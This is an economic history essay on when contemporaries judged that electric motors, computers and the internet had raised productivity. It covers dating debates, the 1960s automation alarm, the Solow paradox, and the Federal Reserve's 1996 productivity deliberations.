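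Some utilities also helped manufacturers electrify. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent them motors and did the engineering and installation free of charge. Firms that already had their own generators were harder to persuade, because few wanted to write off equipment that worked. David and Wright argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because replacing a serviceable factory was not profitable. High investment in the 1920s gave firms many more opportunities to build from scratch.

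### Rival datings

Other economic historians have proposed different periods. Most of the disagreement comes from their measuring different things.

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electrical era from 1894, when it begins under their 1 percent rule, to 1930, when adoption had levelled off. These dates cover the spread of electricity, so they do not conflict with the surge in productivity after 1919, which came in the last third of the era.

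In 2003 Alexander Field called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century, based on total factor productivity across the private economy outside farming. He measured from 1929 to 1941 because 1941 was the first year since 1929 in which unemployment averaged below 10 percent. He first found growth of 2.31 percent a year, and later raised it to 2.78 to allow for the economy still running below capacity in 1941. In his data, each extra point of unemployment went with total factor productivity about 0.92 percent lower. Unemployment in 1941 was 9.9 percent, or 6.1 points above its 1948 level, so full employment would have made productivity about 5.6 percent higher. Spread over twelve years, that adds 0.47 points a year.

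In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer object to both the adjustment and the figures it uses. The unemployment rate Field used counted people on government relief jobs as unemployed. Without them, the rate for 1941 was about 6 percent, and the adjustment shrinks to 2.1 percent in all. Wages and prices were also rising fast that year, which suggests that the economy had little slack left, so Bakker and his coauthors would make no adjustment.

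Their larger change was to count better-educated workers as more labour input, which leaves less growth unexplained. Kendrick had allowed for people moving into better-paid occupations, but not for the extra schooling of people within each occupation, at a time when high-school enrolment rose from 11 percent of 14- to 17-year-olds in 1900 to 68 percent in 1938. With this change, total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1899 to 1941, compared with Kendrick's 1.7 percent. They find growth of 1.86 percent a year for 1929 to 1941, compared with 1.98 percent for 1948 to 1960 and 2.21 percent for 1960 to 1973.

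The 1930s were therefore not the century's fastest decade for productivity growth. They were still the fastest period before the war for the private economy as a whole, though not for manufacturing, where growth was much faster in the 1920s. Even if Field were right about the decade, that would not show that electricity had its greatest effect then, because the gains came from many sectors, including a large part of the services.

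In 1999 Robert Gordon described a much longer episode, "one big wave" of productivity growth from 1891 to 1972. His 2016 estimates put the fastest growth between 1920 and 1970, when total factor productivity rose by 1.89 percent a year, compared with 0.46 percent from 1890 to 1920 and 0.64 percent from 1970 to 2014. He attributes the wave to four clusters of "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and entertainment and communications. The clusters include derivative inventions such as supermarkets and interstate highways. Because the wave had so many causes, we cannot use it to date electricity's effect, although its rise in the 1920s fits the evidence from factories.

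The evidence for a break in 1920 is also weaker for the whole economy than for manufacturing. Moses Abramovitz and David adjusted for changes in the quality of labour and capital, and found growth of 1.43 percent a year from 1929 to 1966, only slightly faster than from 1890 to 1929. Their results differ from Gordon's partly because they put the 1920s in the earlier period, which raises that period's average and hides a break in 1919.

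### How large a share for electricity?

Gordon did not calculate how much each cluster contributed to productivity growth, so Bakker and colleagues did, using 38 sectors. A sector's contribution is its total factor productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy's value added. A sector with growth of 5 percent a year and 2 percent of value added contributes 0.1 percentage points, while one with growth of 1 percent and 14 percent of value added, about the size of wholesale and retail trade, contributes 0.14. Electric utilities had some of the fastest productivity growth between 1899 and 1941, but the largest contributions came from trade, railways and farming.

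By this estimate, the four clusters together supplied about 38 percent of growth in total factor productivity. The share falls to 21 percent without wholesale and retail trade, which Gordon's scheme includes because shops depended on cars and lorries. Electricity was only one of the four clusters, so its direct share was smaller still.

The method probably understates electricity's contribution, however. If a furniture maker raised productivity by rearranging a workshop around electric motors, the calculation counts the gain under furniture. Economists call such gains spillovers if the user does not pay the supplier for them. Bakker and colleagues looked for spillovers by comparing industries, much as David had, in both the 1920s and the 1930s. They rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity and the other great inventions drove productivity growth, though they allowed that including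 spillovers could raise the inventions' share in the 1930s from 45 to 55 percent. They also warned that there is no agreed way to measure spillovers. The abstract of the published version, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, is milder, and describes the four inventions as important but less dominant than their predecessors in the British industrial revolution.

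Their own figures support the usual dating in one respect, since they show that the productivity surge of the 1920s happened mostly in factories, whatever its cause. Manufacturing accounted for about three-quarters of all growth in total factor productivity between 1919 and 1929, though it produced only about a quarter of the economy's value added.

### Patents and other countries

In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electrical inventions of the 1920s had influenced as many fields as a general-purpose technology should. They found that electrical patents were original and broad in scope, but that the later patents citing them came from a narrower range of fields than those citing other patents. This weakens the case for treating electricity as uniquely general. It provides little evidence about when electrification took effect, and a factory owner could gain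 a great deal from a motor without inventing anything.

Other countries provide a better test because they electrified at different times. If electric motors caused the American surge, similar surges should have followed elsewhere after a delay. Ristuccia and Solomou tested this in 2002 for the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. In 1925 British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1912. Through most of the next decade, American factories used about three times as much per worker as British and German ones.

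Britain and Japan fit the expectation fairly well. Labour productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.5 percent a year from 1913 to 1929 and by 2.5 percent from 1929 to 1937. In Japan it grew by 0.9 percent a year from 1896 to 1927 and by 3.1 percent from 1927 to 1938. Germany does not fit, because its growth of 2.8 percent a year from 1925 to 1938 was fast but hardly faster than the 2.7 percent of 1902 to 1913, and it never made up the ground lost in the war and the years after. The two economists suggested that Germany's economic troubles and, later, its heavily regulated economy had hidden the effect. That may be so, but the explanation is not very secure if one country in four has to be treated as a special case.

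Economic historians later became more doubtful that electrification raised productivity generally. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) concluded that electric power had brought no general boost to productivity, and that the gains varied widely between countries and industries. Their finding does not contradict the American evidence, but it makes the American case look less like a general pattern and gives more weight to the wages, power prices and investment that David and Wright described.

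Their 2002 paper also gives the earliest serious date for the productivity effect. They used a statistical filter that separates the lasting trend in a series from its short-run swings, and found that trend growth in American manufacturing labour productivity sped up between 1906 and 1924 and then stayed at the higher rate. They attributed much of the further jump in the 1920s to the business cycle. Such filters tend to spread a sudden break over the surrounding years, so the 1906 start may be partly an artefact. The method does guard against the opposite mistake of choosing 1919 just because a census was taken that year.

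### Which dates can be defended?

For the United States, the evidence supports a range on each measure of arrival.

| Measure | Defensible dates | What sets the range |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1876–1888 | From the start of Edison's work on lamps and central stations to Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor |
| First sale | 1882–1892 | Edison's first sales of power; Westinghouse's first sales of Tesla's motor |
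| Take-off of adoption | 1894–1904 | The middle sector reached 1 percent adoption in 1894; motors reached 11 percent of factory drive in 1904 |
| Half-way adoption | About 1914 to the 1920s | Motors reached half of their 1929 share in about 1914 and half of all factory drive just before 1919; unit drive became the commonest form only after the war |
| Effect on productivity in manufacturing | 1906–1929, most likely from 1919 | Ristuccia and Solomou's trend begins to rise in 1906; David and Wright's surge runs from 1919 to 1929 |
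| Effect on productivity in the whole economy | From 1919 or 1920, with no agreed peak | Kendrick's and Gordon's estimates speed up then; the peak falls in the 1930s for Field and after 1948 for Bakker and colleagues |

David has pointed out that half-way adoption and the productivity surge should come close together. If a new method needs 20 percent fewer inputs than the old one and spreads along the S-shaped curve, average productivity grows fastest when about 53 percent of output has switched, slightly after adoption is fastest. Motors came to provide more than half of factory drive just before the surge began, as this calculation implies. David nevertheless warned against reading too much into the match, because the same calculation applies to any cost-saving technology and doesn't show how large the gain will be.

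The last row is the weakest because it dates growth in the whole economy, which cars, chemicals and better schools also raised. Nobody has separated out electricity's contribution in a way that other researchers accept. By any of these datings, a contemporary who said that electricity had raised productivity in American factories would have been too early in 1900 and right by 1929. For the years between 1906 and 1919, the answer depends on whether one trusts the smoothed trend or the decade averages.

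## When did observers think computers had changed the economy, and when did they?

People judging the computer's effect, unlike observers of the electric motor, had regular estimates of output per hour for the whole economy. These figures settled some arguments but did not prevent large errors. In 1964 a group of well-known Americans cited them as evidence that computers were overwhelming the economy, while economists in 1987 used them to argue that computers had done almost nothing for it.

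### The automation alarm

Alarm about computers began before they were on general sale. In August 1949 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, predicting "the factory without employees" and guessing that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*).

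A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described how such a factory would work. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and similar instruments would send readings to a high-speed computer, which would run the assembly line from instructions on tape. He thought the new tools would take ten to twenty years "to come into their own" and expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He said the timing was largely an economic matter, on which he was no expert.

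Language Log's *AI panics*, a 2016 blog post by the linguist Mark Liberman, quotes these passages at length. Liberman thought Wiener had seriously underestimated how hard it is to make machines recognise patterns and to control robots. One reader disagreed, pointing out that General Motors had installed its first assembly-line robot in 1961 and that Fiat was advertising a car "built by robots" by the end of the 1970s. Wiener's date was therefore reasonable for the first use of such machines, but his forecast of mass unemployment failed. The ten to twenty years he predicted ended between 1959 and 1970, and in 1966 American unemployment was below 4 percent. The economist Brozen (1966) remarked in *Automation* that the predicted ruin had been postponed by at least 17 years and that people were still forecasting it.

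Around 1950 Time's *Science* column reported that many hard-headed businessmen agreed that Wiener's "cybernetic revolution" was in progress. They may have been thinking of simpler automatic controls, which chemical plants already used. If they meant computers, they were early by every measure except the date of invention. The Univac, usually counted as the first American computer on general sale, reached its first customer, the Census Bureau, in 1951.

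In the August 1963 preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become a serious difficulty of modern society.

The consultant John Diebold, whose 1952 book did much to popularise the word "automation", was more interested in how firms used the machines. He argued that firms should stop mechanising one task at a time and treat a whole production or information process as a single system. The engineer F. B. Duncan had made a similar point about machine tools and electric motors in 1904. By the mid-1960s Diebold was also writing that technological change was accelerating, and he wanted governments to study its human and economic consequences.

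### Herbert Simon's two kinds of forecast

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, was much bolder about machines than about their economic effects. In a 1957 speech written with his colleague Allen Newell, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), he said there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the full range of problems open to the human mind within a "visible future". Simon and Newell also forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, a web page that tracks such forecasts, lists this one as wrong.

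Yet Simon did not expect mass unemployment, because he thought employers would divide work according to comparative advantage. In his example, a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. As long as computer time costs something, a firm gains more by using it for arithmetic. Bookkeepers become a smaller share of the staff and stenographers a larger one, even though the computer is faster at both jobs.

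In a 1960 essay about the corporation of 1985, Simon applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. He expected people to keep their advantage in flexible problem-solving, in using their senses and hands, and in walking over rough ground to where those abilities were needed. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that these predictions held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known ones about artificial intelligence.

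In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon also projected an average income of $14,000 a year for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006. Doubling in twenty years requires growth of about 3.5 percent a year. Output per hour actually grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 1972 to 1988, and at that rate doubling takes more than fifty years. Simon was right that automation would not make labour redundant, but he greatly overestimated how fast the economy would grow.

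### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on simultaneous revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington. They dated the "first visible upsurge" of cybernation to 1960.

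The committee's evidence was partly statistical. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year in 1961, 1962 and 1963, faster than the long-run or postwar average. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent throughout the decade, and the committee thought that over eight million people were actually out of work, twice the official count. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It also said that a durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced.

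They inferred from this that private firms would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years, and that there would be a permanent jobless class despite potential abundance. They wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, spend at least $2 billion a year on public works, and use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation. The White House replied on 6 April that the President had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

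The productivity figures were roughly right. Ben Seligman, one of the signatories, gave similar ones in Commentary's *Automation and the State*, with growth of 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947, about 3 percent from 1947 to 1960, and 3.6 percent from 1960 to 1963. But the last period began in a recession. Output per hour usually rises quickly in a recovery because firms have kept some underused staff and can now use them fully, so growth over those three years is weak evidence of the trend.

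The early 1960s also look less exceptional without farming. The sociologist Daniel Bell pointed out in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that the largest gain had been in agriculture, at 5.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1959. He attributed it to surplus workers leaving the land for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing, output per hour had grown by about 2.5 percent a year since the war.

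Bell also cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which found that 16 were unlikely to use computers in the coming decade and that six would use them only in offices. Of the 14 that might use them to control production, eight, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanised. In ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees, computers had displaced 1,628 people in three years, and no more than 2 percent of those had lost their jobs. Bell conceded that the agencies could reassign people easily because the government was growing.

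Seligman and Bell made nearly the same calculation. Seligman multiplied a private labour force of 60 million by productivity growth of 3.6 percent, and Bell multiplied 70 million workers by 3 percent. Each concluded that the economy needed about two million new jobs a year to offset productivity growth, plus 1.5 million for new workers. They disagreed about whether the economy could create them. The committee thought the old system of distributing income through jobs was breaking down, while Bell thought the government had let demand grow too slowly.

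### The commission of 1966

In July 1964 a Senate subcommittee took evidence on a proposed national commission (US Senate, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964), and Johnson signed the law creating it in August. The fourteen members included Reuther, Bell, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and the MIT economist Robert Solow. A reviewer of the commission's work noted in The New York Review of Books that the economy was already booming when Congress set it up to calm fears of technological unemployment.

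*Technology and the American Economy*, the February 1966 report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, found that technological change had sped up in recent decades but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred". Output per hour in the private economy grew at a trend rate of 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of World War II and 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. Outside farming, the rate rose only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, and the earlier period included the Depression.

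The commission blamed unemployment on weak demand. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4 percent a year, while the labour force and productivity grew faster than usual. It calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965.

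The recovery provided a good test of the two explanations. If machines had made less-educated workers unemployable, extra demand should have helped them little, but after the tax cut of early 1964 it helped them most. During 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The commission explained that employers first hire the applicants they find most attractive, so the least educated, at the back of the queue, gain most when employers need more workers. It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", though its members stressed that computers did displace particular people in particular places.

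The commission relied on studies of how long inventions took to come into use and spread. Frank Lynn examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from a basic discovery to a commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after the Second World War. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and also found about 14 years between invention and first use. It then took one to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to copy the innovation. Mansfield saw only a slight and unclear tendency for new methods to spread faster than before. The commission concluded that most discoveries that would matter economically by 1976 were already identifiable. Bell went further in another piece for The New York Review of Books, saying that no technology still unknown was likely to be important before 1985. Both forecasts were fairly accurate.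 Intel's first microprocessor appeared in 1971, and some industries did little computing until after 1985.

The commission was less accurate about growth. It thought technological change might speed up further, and its chairman wrote that productivity growth might accelerate in the decade ahead. Instead, productivity growth began a long slowdown within a few years. The committee of 1964 and the commission of 1966 disagreed sharply about conditions at the time, but neither expected the slowdown.

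Although the members rejected the idea of a computer revolution, some of their recommendations resembled the committee's. They called for a minimum family income, for the government to act as employer of last resort, and for a national computer system to match workers with jobs. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM sold them. Reuther and four others complained that the report lacked urgency.

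Congress did not enact the guaranteed income or the permanent job guarantee. President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, a limited income floor for families, passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate. The 1964 tax cut did more to reduce unemployment than any measure aimed at automation, and it took effect before the commission had met. By the time the commission reported, concern was shifting to inflation.

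Fear of automation persisted despite high employment. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner, who signed the Triple Revolution statement, warning that machines were gradually making human labour itself redundant. In 1966 Heilbroner accepted that employment was high but objected to Simon's optimism about the long run. His objection was about the future, so that year's employment figures could not refute it.

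### From "Machine of the Year" to the Solow paradox

By the early 1980s popular writers were again announcing, more enthusiastically than before, that the computer had arrived. In January 1983 *Time* named it "Machine of the Year" in place of the usual person, and said in its cover story that the long-predicted information revolution was here. Sales of personal computers had roughly doubled in each of the two previous years, so this was a fair date for their adoption in offices and homes, but much too early for any effect on national productivity.

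Four years later Stephen Roach, an economist at the investment bank Morgan Stanley, made the case for doubt. He calculated that between the mid-1970s and 1986 output per production worker rose by about 17 percent, while output per information worker, meaning mostly office staff, fell by nearly 7 percent, even though offices had received most of the computers.

Roach's comparison of output per production worker with output per office worker partly reflects how firms divide their staff between the two groups. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 units with 60 people on the shop floor and 40 in the office. It buys a planning system, moves ten people from the floor to the office, and still makes 1,000 units. Output per production worker rises from 16.7 to 20, and output per office worker falls from 25 to 20, though the firm is as productive as before. Roach's figures showed that offices had grown, but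 not that the computers in them were useless.

In July 1987 Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics that October, made the same complaint in a book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox. David recalled that economists almost overnight began treating it as the leading puzzle of the late twentieth century.

Productivity growth slowed while firms were spending heavily on computers. On Abramovitz and David's adjusted measure, total factor productivity grew by 1.43 percent a year in 1929–1966 but by 0.04 percent in 1966–1989. Labour productivity outside farming grew by 0.83 percent a year between 1988 and 1996, slower than the 1.3 percent of the previous sixteen years and more than two percentage points below the pace of 1950 to 1972.

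Early studies of manufacturing also found little return on computers. Gary Loveman examined data from 1978 to 1984 on about 60 business units and found that extra spending on information technology had added little or nothing to their output. In 1991 Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt estimated that an extra dollar of high-technology capital in manufacturing returned only about 80 cents.

David sorted the explanations into three groups. Some economists thought the statistics missed much of what computers produced. Others thought enthusiasts had exaggerated both the benefits of the machines and how much firms were spending on them. David belonged to a third group, who expected large gains after a long and costly transition, as with electric motors. He also pointed out that rapid invention and slow total factor productivity growth had occurred together before. From the 1830s to the 1880s,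 most of the growth in American labour productivity came from giving workers more capital.

### Why the total effect was small

Part of the puzzle disappears once we ask how large an effect to expect. Daniel Sichel, an economist who worked at the Federal Reserve, did the calculation in a 1997 book. It uses the growth formula from the bakery example: an input's contribution to growth is its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. For 1987 to 1993 the numbers were:

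| Input | Share of income | Growth per year | Contribution to growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.9% | 17% | 0.15 points |
| Software | 0.7% | 15% | 0.11 points |
| Together | 1.6% | | 0.26 points |

The growth rates are high because they include improvements in quality. If a firm replaces a computer with one twice as powerful at the same price, economists count the firm's computer stock as having doubled. The shares are low because, even after decades of buying, computers were still a small part of all the buildings, vehicles and machinery in use. With the computer stock growing at 17 percent a year, income from computers would have had to be nearly 6 percent of national income to add a full percentage point to economic growth.

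A quarter of a point a year raises output by about 5 percent over twenty years. But annual growth swings by several points between booms and recessions, so nobody in 1987 could have picked out the computers' share from the totals. The quarter point is also a gross figure, since without computers firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have added to growth.

Sichel's calculation shows why computers did not revive productivity growth but, as David objected, it does not explain why growth collapsed. It also assumes that computers earned only a normal return for the firms that bought them and gave no free benefits to anyone else. David added that this would be puzzling if true, because a technology that links so many users ought to bring gains beyond those its buyers collect.

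### Effects that the totals missed

Computers had already had some effects in industries where national statistics recorded them poorly. In 1986 Timothy Bresnahan studied mainframe computers, the large central machines of the period, in American banks, insurers and other financial firms from 1958 to 1972. These firms were among the earliest heavy users, and their output was hard to measure. Government statisticians largely inferred banks' output from how much their staff worked, so measured productivity could hardly grow.

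Bresnahan therefore worked from what the firms were willing to buy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a bank buys 10 units of computing when a unit costs $100, and 200 units once the price has dropped to $10. It saves $90 on each of the first 10 units, or $900. Each of the other 190 must be worth between $10 and $100 to the bank, or it would have bought them earlier or not at all. If their value falls steadily across that range, the bank gains an average of $45 on each, or $8,550 in all. The total gain is $9,450, compared with spending of $2,000.

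Bresnahan estimated that the real gains were at least five times what the financial firms spent on the computers. His estimate depends on the strong assumption that competition pushed firms to buy what their customers valued, even though banking was heavily regulated at the time. Even half that gain would have been considerable, and it came fifteen years or more before Solow's remark.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested the paradox with better data, covering 367 large American firms between 1987 and 1991. They estimated how much more a firm produced if it had more computer capital but the same amounts of other capital and staff. An extra dollar of computer capital went with about 81 cents of extra output a year. Much of this return had to pay for replacing computers, which lose value quickly, but it was still higher than the return on other capital. In their 1996 paper, they concluded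 that the paradox had disappeared by 1991, at least among these firms.

Well-managed firms may buy more computers, in which case good management produced some of the 81 cents. In a later study of 527 large firms, Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared changes within firms, which removes any lasting difference in quality between them. Over one year, computers contributed about what they cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed this to the reorganisation and other complementary investment that firms made alongside the computers.

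These results are compatible with Sichel's arithmetic. If computers earned twice the normal return across the whole economy, their contribution would double to about half a percentage point a year, still much less than the slowdown. The firms in the samples were large, and their gains could be partly losses for smaller competitors.

### Later datings

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the computer era to 1971, when computers and software reached 1 percent of the capital stock in the median sector, the same rule they used for electricity. Intel's microprocessor came out that year. They note that mainframes had predicted the result of the 1952 presidential election nearly two decades earlier. Computers spread much less evenly across sectors than electric motors had. By 1975 information technology made up more than 5 percent of capital in six of 62 sectors, while others adopted little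 of it until after 1985.

Jovanovic and Rousseau could not date the half-way point of computer adoption, because adoption was still rising when they wrote. In their 2003 draft, they wrote that "to some extent" people were still waiting for computers to show up in the productivity figures. In the 2005 version, they wrote that the effect seemed to be appearing "only now".

Estimates of capital deepening suggest that computers began to affect the economy earlier. In 2000 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated that information technology capital, including communications equipment, added about half a percentage point a year to US economic growth from 1974 to 1990. This contribution became easy to see only when productivity growth picked up after 1995.

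| Measure | Defensible date for computers |
|---|---|
| Invention | Mid-1940s |
| First sale | About 1951 |
| Take-off of adoption | 1971, by the 1 percent rule |
| Half-way adoption | Not yet datable in 2005 |
| Effect on productivity | Large gains in finance by 1972; about half a point of national growth from the 1970s; visible in the totals from the later 1990s |

The main contemporary claims compare with these dates as follows.

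| Who and when | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949–50 | Mass unemployment in ten to twenty years | Forecast; wrong |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines that think, learn and create exist | Dating of an invention; depends on the meaning of "think", and says nothing about the economy |
| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Cybernation has visibly raised productivity growth since 1960 | Early call, by about 35 years for the national totals |
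| Commission, 1966 | No sharp break so far | Dating; right |
| Commission, 1966 | The pace of change may increase | Tentative forecast; productivity growth fell instead |
| *Time*, 1983 | The information revolution has arrived | Fair for adoption; early by more than a decade for national productivity |
| Roach, 1987 | Computers have not made offices more productive | Probably a late call, at least for finance |
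| Solow, 1987 | The computer age is missing from the productivity statistics | Right about the statistics; a late call if it means that computers had no effect |

The verdict on the committee assumes that computers' contribution has to be visible in the totals, as its members claimed it was. Computers may have added a little to growth in the early 1960s, but the 3.5 percent the committee cited could not have come from them. On Sichel's formula, computers would have added 0.1 percentage points to growth even if they had earned 0.2 percent of income and their stock had grown by 50 percent a year.

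## Was the internet boom of the 1990s recognised too early or too late?

About 14 percent of American adults were online in 1995, and about half were by 2000. American productivity growth also sped up during those years, after two decades in which computers had seemed to do little for it. Contemporaries had to judge whether the two trends were connected using figures that statisticians later revised heavily.

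### Doubters and enthusiasts

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, wrote in *Newsweek* in February 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and airline tickets over the network, and pointed out that his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet handled in a month. He was right about 1995, and online sales were still only about 0.6 percent of retail trade when the Census Bureau first measured them, for the last quarter of 1999. His mistake was to assume that the network's limitations were permanent.

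In June 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine *Red Herring* that the internet's growth would slow drastically, and that by 2005 or so it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. Enthusiasts held that a network's value grows with the number of possible connections between users, which rises from 45 to 190 when the number of users doubles from ten to twenty. Krugman replied that most people have nothing to say to each other. His forecast is easier to check than most because it has a date, but nobody has measured the fax machine's effect on productivity.

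In 2000, Robert Gordon accepted that national productivity growth had picked up, but attributed part of the increase to the economic boom. He argued that productivity growth had not increased in nearly 90 percent of the economy, and that the gains came mainly from factories making computers and other durable goods. He also thought that much of what people did on the internet replaced things they already did in other ways, such as ordering from a paper catalogue.

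The "new economy" writers took the other side. *Business Week* announced the "triumph of the new economy" in December 1996. In July 1997, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden predicted in *Wired* that a long boom that had begun in 1980 would last until 2020. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, rose from about 1,000 in mid-1995 to just over 5,000 in March 2000. By October 2002 it had lost 78 percent of its value.

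Most professional economists were closer to the doubters. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a recent vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, put trend growth in labour productivity at 1.1 percent a year, its average since 1974.

### Greenspan's argument with the data

Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had begun to suspect a change before most people had heard of the web. His reasoning is unusually well documented, because the Federal Open Market Committee, the group that sets interest rates, releases transcripts of its meetings after about five years. Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis have traced the debate through them, most fully in Anderson and Kliesen (2011), in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*

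In December 1992 Greenspan offered the committee two explanations for a recent jump in output per hour. Firms might be tightening up after a recession, which could raise productivity only for a while, or the long-run rate might have risen because good software had finally let firms use the computers they had bought. He said nobody would know for some time. By March 1993 he suspected the improvement was "basically real". In a speech in December 1994 he borrowed Paul David's comparison between computers and electric motors to explain why the gains had taken so long.

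Alan Greenspan made his boldest statement about the new technology in private, in December 1995. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) reports that he told the Federal Open Market Committee that such technological changes appeared only "once every century, or 50 years". He also said that the productivity data were "lousy" and that it would take five to ten years to be sure whether he was right.

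Greenspan was much more careful in public. In Senate testimony in July 1996, he asked whether inflation no longer threatened the economy as it once had, and answered, "The simple answer, in our judgment, is no" (Greenspan 1996, *The Federal Reserve's semiannual monetary policy report*). He said new technology was making equipment more efficient and workers more anxious about their jobs, but he expected the effect on wages and prices to be temporary. A year later he told Congress that the changes might be a "once or twice in a century phenomenon" or just an unusual business cycle, and that he doubted anyone could know which.

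Greenspan's case against the official data rested partly on simple accounting. A firm's labour cost per unit of output grows at roughly the rate of hourly pay minus the rate of productivity growth. Suppose pay rises by 3.5 percent a year and productivity by 0.5 percent, so that labour costs per unit rise by 3 percent. If firms raise prices by only 2 percent, labour takes a growing share of each sale and profit margins should shrink. In the mid-1990s prices were rising slowly, but profits were strong. At least one of the figures had to be wrong, and he thought it was the productivity figure.

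The figures for services made Greenspan more suspicious. Productivity in manufacturing was growing well, so the low national average implied that it was falling elsewhere, in businesses that had spent heavily on computers. In 1996 he asked two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the data sector by sector. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people found believable. He later described this study as his main evidence against colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates.

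However, the study did not show that productivity growth had sped up, which was what Greenspan most needed to show. If statisticians had understated growth in service productivity by the same amount every year since the 1970s, actual growth had always been higher than the published rate but had not accelerated. The economy would then have had no more room to grow without inflation than before. The published figures could have missed an acceleration only if the error was growing. The Federal Reserve's staff made this point in a February 1997 report to Congress, saying it was unclear whether the understatement had grown. Greenspan had to look for evidence of a change elsewhere, in orders for high-tech equipment, which had picked up in 1993, and in profits and prices. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* describes him piecing this together from scattered reports by individual firms.

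### The decision of 1996

The committee had to decide whether to raise its main interest rate, then 5.25 percent. Unemployment was 5.6 percent in May 1996, and the staff thought inflation would start to rise if unemployment fell below a level somewhere between 5.5 and 6 percent. If the staff were right, the committee needed to act soon, because interest rates take many months to affect prices.

In July the committee left the rate unchanged but agreed that its next move was more likely to be up than down. According to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Minutes* (1996), most members thought that growth would slow, that inflation would build only gradually if at all, and that a small change in policy could then reverse it. Others saw little sign of a slowdown and feared that waiting would force a larger and more disruptive rate increase later. Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve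 Bank, voted against the decision because he wanted a modest increase immediately.

By August 1996 unemployment had fallen to 5.1 percent. The Mail & Guardian reported that year that most of the twelve regional Federal Reserve bank presidents did not believe the economy had changed very much. Many outsiders agreed. According to CEPR (2016), the economist Martin Feldstein put the threshold for rising inflation at 6.23 percent unemployment and thought he was unlikely to be wrong. He called for much tighter policy. Most Wall Street analysts expected an interest rate rise in September.

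On 24 September the committee again held the rate. Its members agreed that the falling productivity measured in services was "implausible" and that actual growth was probably higher than the published figures. They still thought inflation was more likely to rise than fall, but nearly all of them said they could support waiting. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) cites Ben Bernanke, a later chairman, as saying that a "substantial minority" favoured tighter policy in the second half of that year. Both accounts can be true, since some members who could accept holding the rate might have preferred to raise it.

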